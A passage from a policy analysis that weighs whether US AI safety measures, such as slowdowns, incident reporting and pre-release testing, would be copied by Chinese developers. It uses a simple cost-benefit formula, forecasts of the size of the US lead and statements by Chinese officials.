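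People disagree about how much of the US lead a measure would use up. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the whole lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Amodei has since proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect the wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates have wide uncertainty. If China carried on at full speed, two months would be between a fifth and a third of the lead Sacks described, and five months would be more than half.

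But Chinese developers might not continue at full speed if US companies slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy data and training environments more cheaply once these are no longer new, and use methods that American laboratories have already proven. If US companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers also wait six months longer to learn from it. The article concludes that delays before release would probably preserve the gap, while limits on computing power or on automated research would remove a sizable part of the lead but not all of it.

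Its estimate that Chinese developers gain about 6.5 months from American outputs rests on thin evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Slower progress at the Chinese frontier would also not count as uptake, because no Chinese developer would have adopted a safety practice. In the formula, it would be a smaller C.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from computing power. He puts the US advantage at about nine to one. He thinks a leading American laboratory, with roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down and still keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three chip-control bills meant to do this. If the controls failed, C would rise. Chinese officials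 who resent the controls may also be less willing to copy US measures, so protecting the lead this way could lower p₁.

For measures that restrict access, C also includes a loss to defenders. One security researcher told Axios that he studies the best models to see which attacks are coming. He worried that restrictions on American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to do this while Chinese models improve.

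An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare treats the idea that domestic regulation is unilateral disarmament as a fallacy. It concedes that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid and protect incumbents. That seems right to me, and it is a reason to look at the cost of each rule. A slogan about racing China applies equally to a requirement to report incidents within 15 days and a ban on training, even though their values of C are very different.

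### The argument that China needs an American example

In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, repeated the demand that Washington regulate at home first. It wanted Washington to prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies", including through an investigation and outside audits of companies like Anthropic.

American supporters of this approach hope it will influence China as well as answer a complaint. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that showing honestly what American companies observe and what they do about it is "a huge way to influence China". She calls the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control might look like. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness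 to China", and then negotiate a slowdown.

Amodei also has a theory of influence, which he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is plausible for companies that compete for the same people, but it probably has little effect on DeepSeek, which competes with Anthropic for few recruits. Foreign customers could put similar pressure on DeepSeek, though. Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that its example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

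The CCTV post offers a rough test of whether an American example is the missing condition. The Center for American Progress finds that the US has already met most of what the post demanded. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, and Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary review. Beijing did agree to an incident channel that month. But in December, after Amodei and Altman had both said their companies were slowing internal development, senior Chinese AI figures meeting in Hong Kong rejected slowing development in China.

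Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the meeting that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, director of an institute on AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but he also urged mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

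These remarks suggest a low p₁ for a general slowdown and a higher one for incident reporting. They also suggest that p₀ for incident reporting is above zero, since Gong could justify it without an American law. Testing before release also seems to have a p₀ above zero. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes Trump's June order on access to models before release as a template for other governments, but predicts that most of them will demand testing regardless of the order. It cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, which predates the order by almost a year.

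Bessent and Toner may therefore both be partly right. China has so far not paused in response to American restraint, but its officials and developers may take AI dangers and incidents more seriously because Americans have been open about them.

### The same short lead, read two ways

A US lead of only a few months can support arguments for or against racing. Officials who fear losing it want to go faster. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that near-parity makes racing worth less and cancelling the race more attractive to both countries, because each has to take the possibility of losing seriously. Lifland reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks that making the risk very small needs many years of slower development, far more than its lead alone gives the US.

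His plan limits the harm from being wrong about China. If negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the US would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. The earlier measure with D = 8 and C = 10 shows how much such an exit can matter. If Chinese developers have a 10 percent chance of following and no chance of acting alone, a permanent measure is worth −0.5. If the US instead drops the measure when China has not followed by the time a fifth of the costs and benefits have arrived, it has a 10 percent chance of gaining 13 (the 15 from China, less the loss of 2 at home) and a 90 percent chance of losing 0.4. The measure is then worth about +0.9.

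The US has to be able to end the trial, and a company's promise or a temporary order is easier to end than a law. The US also has to be able to tell whether China has followed, which would be hard if the measure were the slowdown in internal research that Lifland's pause requires. A trial also works badly if the lead is hard to win back.

### How evidence should change the estimate

Each kind of evidence about Chinese practice bears on some of these terms and leaves others alone.

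| Evidence | p₁ | p₀ | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese text shares arbitrary details with an American one | Up, for texts | No change | No change |
| Chinese or European rules ask for the same thing | Up | Up, by about as much | Up if officials check |
| Chinese models reach a dangerous ability themselves | Up | Up | Up, for that danger |
| A company names who decides and publishes results with every model | No change | No change | Up |
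| Independent tests find that safeguards have improved | No change | No change | Up |
| A company gives up revenue soon after an American company did, with no pressure at home | Up | No change | Up |
| Chinese developers keep testing after American ones stop | No change | Up | Up |
| Chinese experts reject a type of measure | Down | Down | No change |
| Earlier foreign rules took years to reach Chinese law | Down, for laws | Down, for laws | No change |

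Good news from China often raises p₁ and p₀ together. If Xi's warning about loss of control raised p₁ for shutdown tests from 0.3 to 0.6 and p₀ from 0.2 to 0.5, Chinese models would probably become safer, but the case for an American law on shutdown tests would be no stronger, because the difference between p₁ and p₀ would still be 0.1.

The formula can also use the earlier estimates of the chance that the American example was the main cause of something Chinese developers had done. If "main cause" means that they would not have done it otherwise, and the American example never discourages anyone from adopting a practice, that chance equals (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. Multiplying it by p₁ gives the difference the formula needs. The table shows this calculation for the measure with D = 8, C = 10 and S = 30, using an invented p₁ of 0.6 and invented depths.

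| Kind of uptake | Chance that the American example was the cause | p₁ − p₀ | q | Value of Chinese uptake | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (the 2024 commitments) | 57% | 0.34 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Procedures (DeepSeek's policy) | 14% | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Conduct (the 2026 releases) | 25% | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.7 | +0.7 |

Shared text is the uptake with the clearest American origin, but it adds little value here because it changes so little of what companies do. The companies' conduct makes the total positive, though its cause is much less certain. If their restrictions turn out to be shallower, with a q of 0.4, the total falls to −0.2. Someone deciding on a US measure of this kind would therefore learn more from independent tests of the models that Moonshot and Tencent say they weakened than from another comparison of texts.
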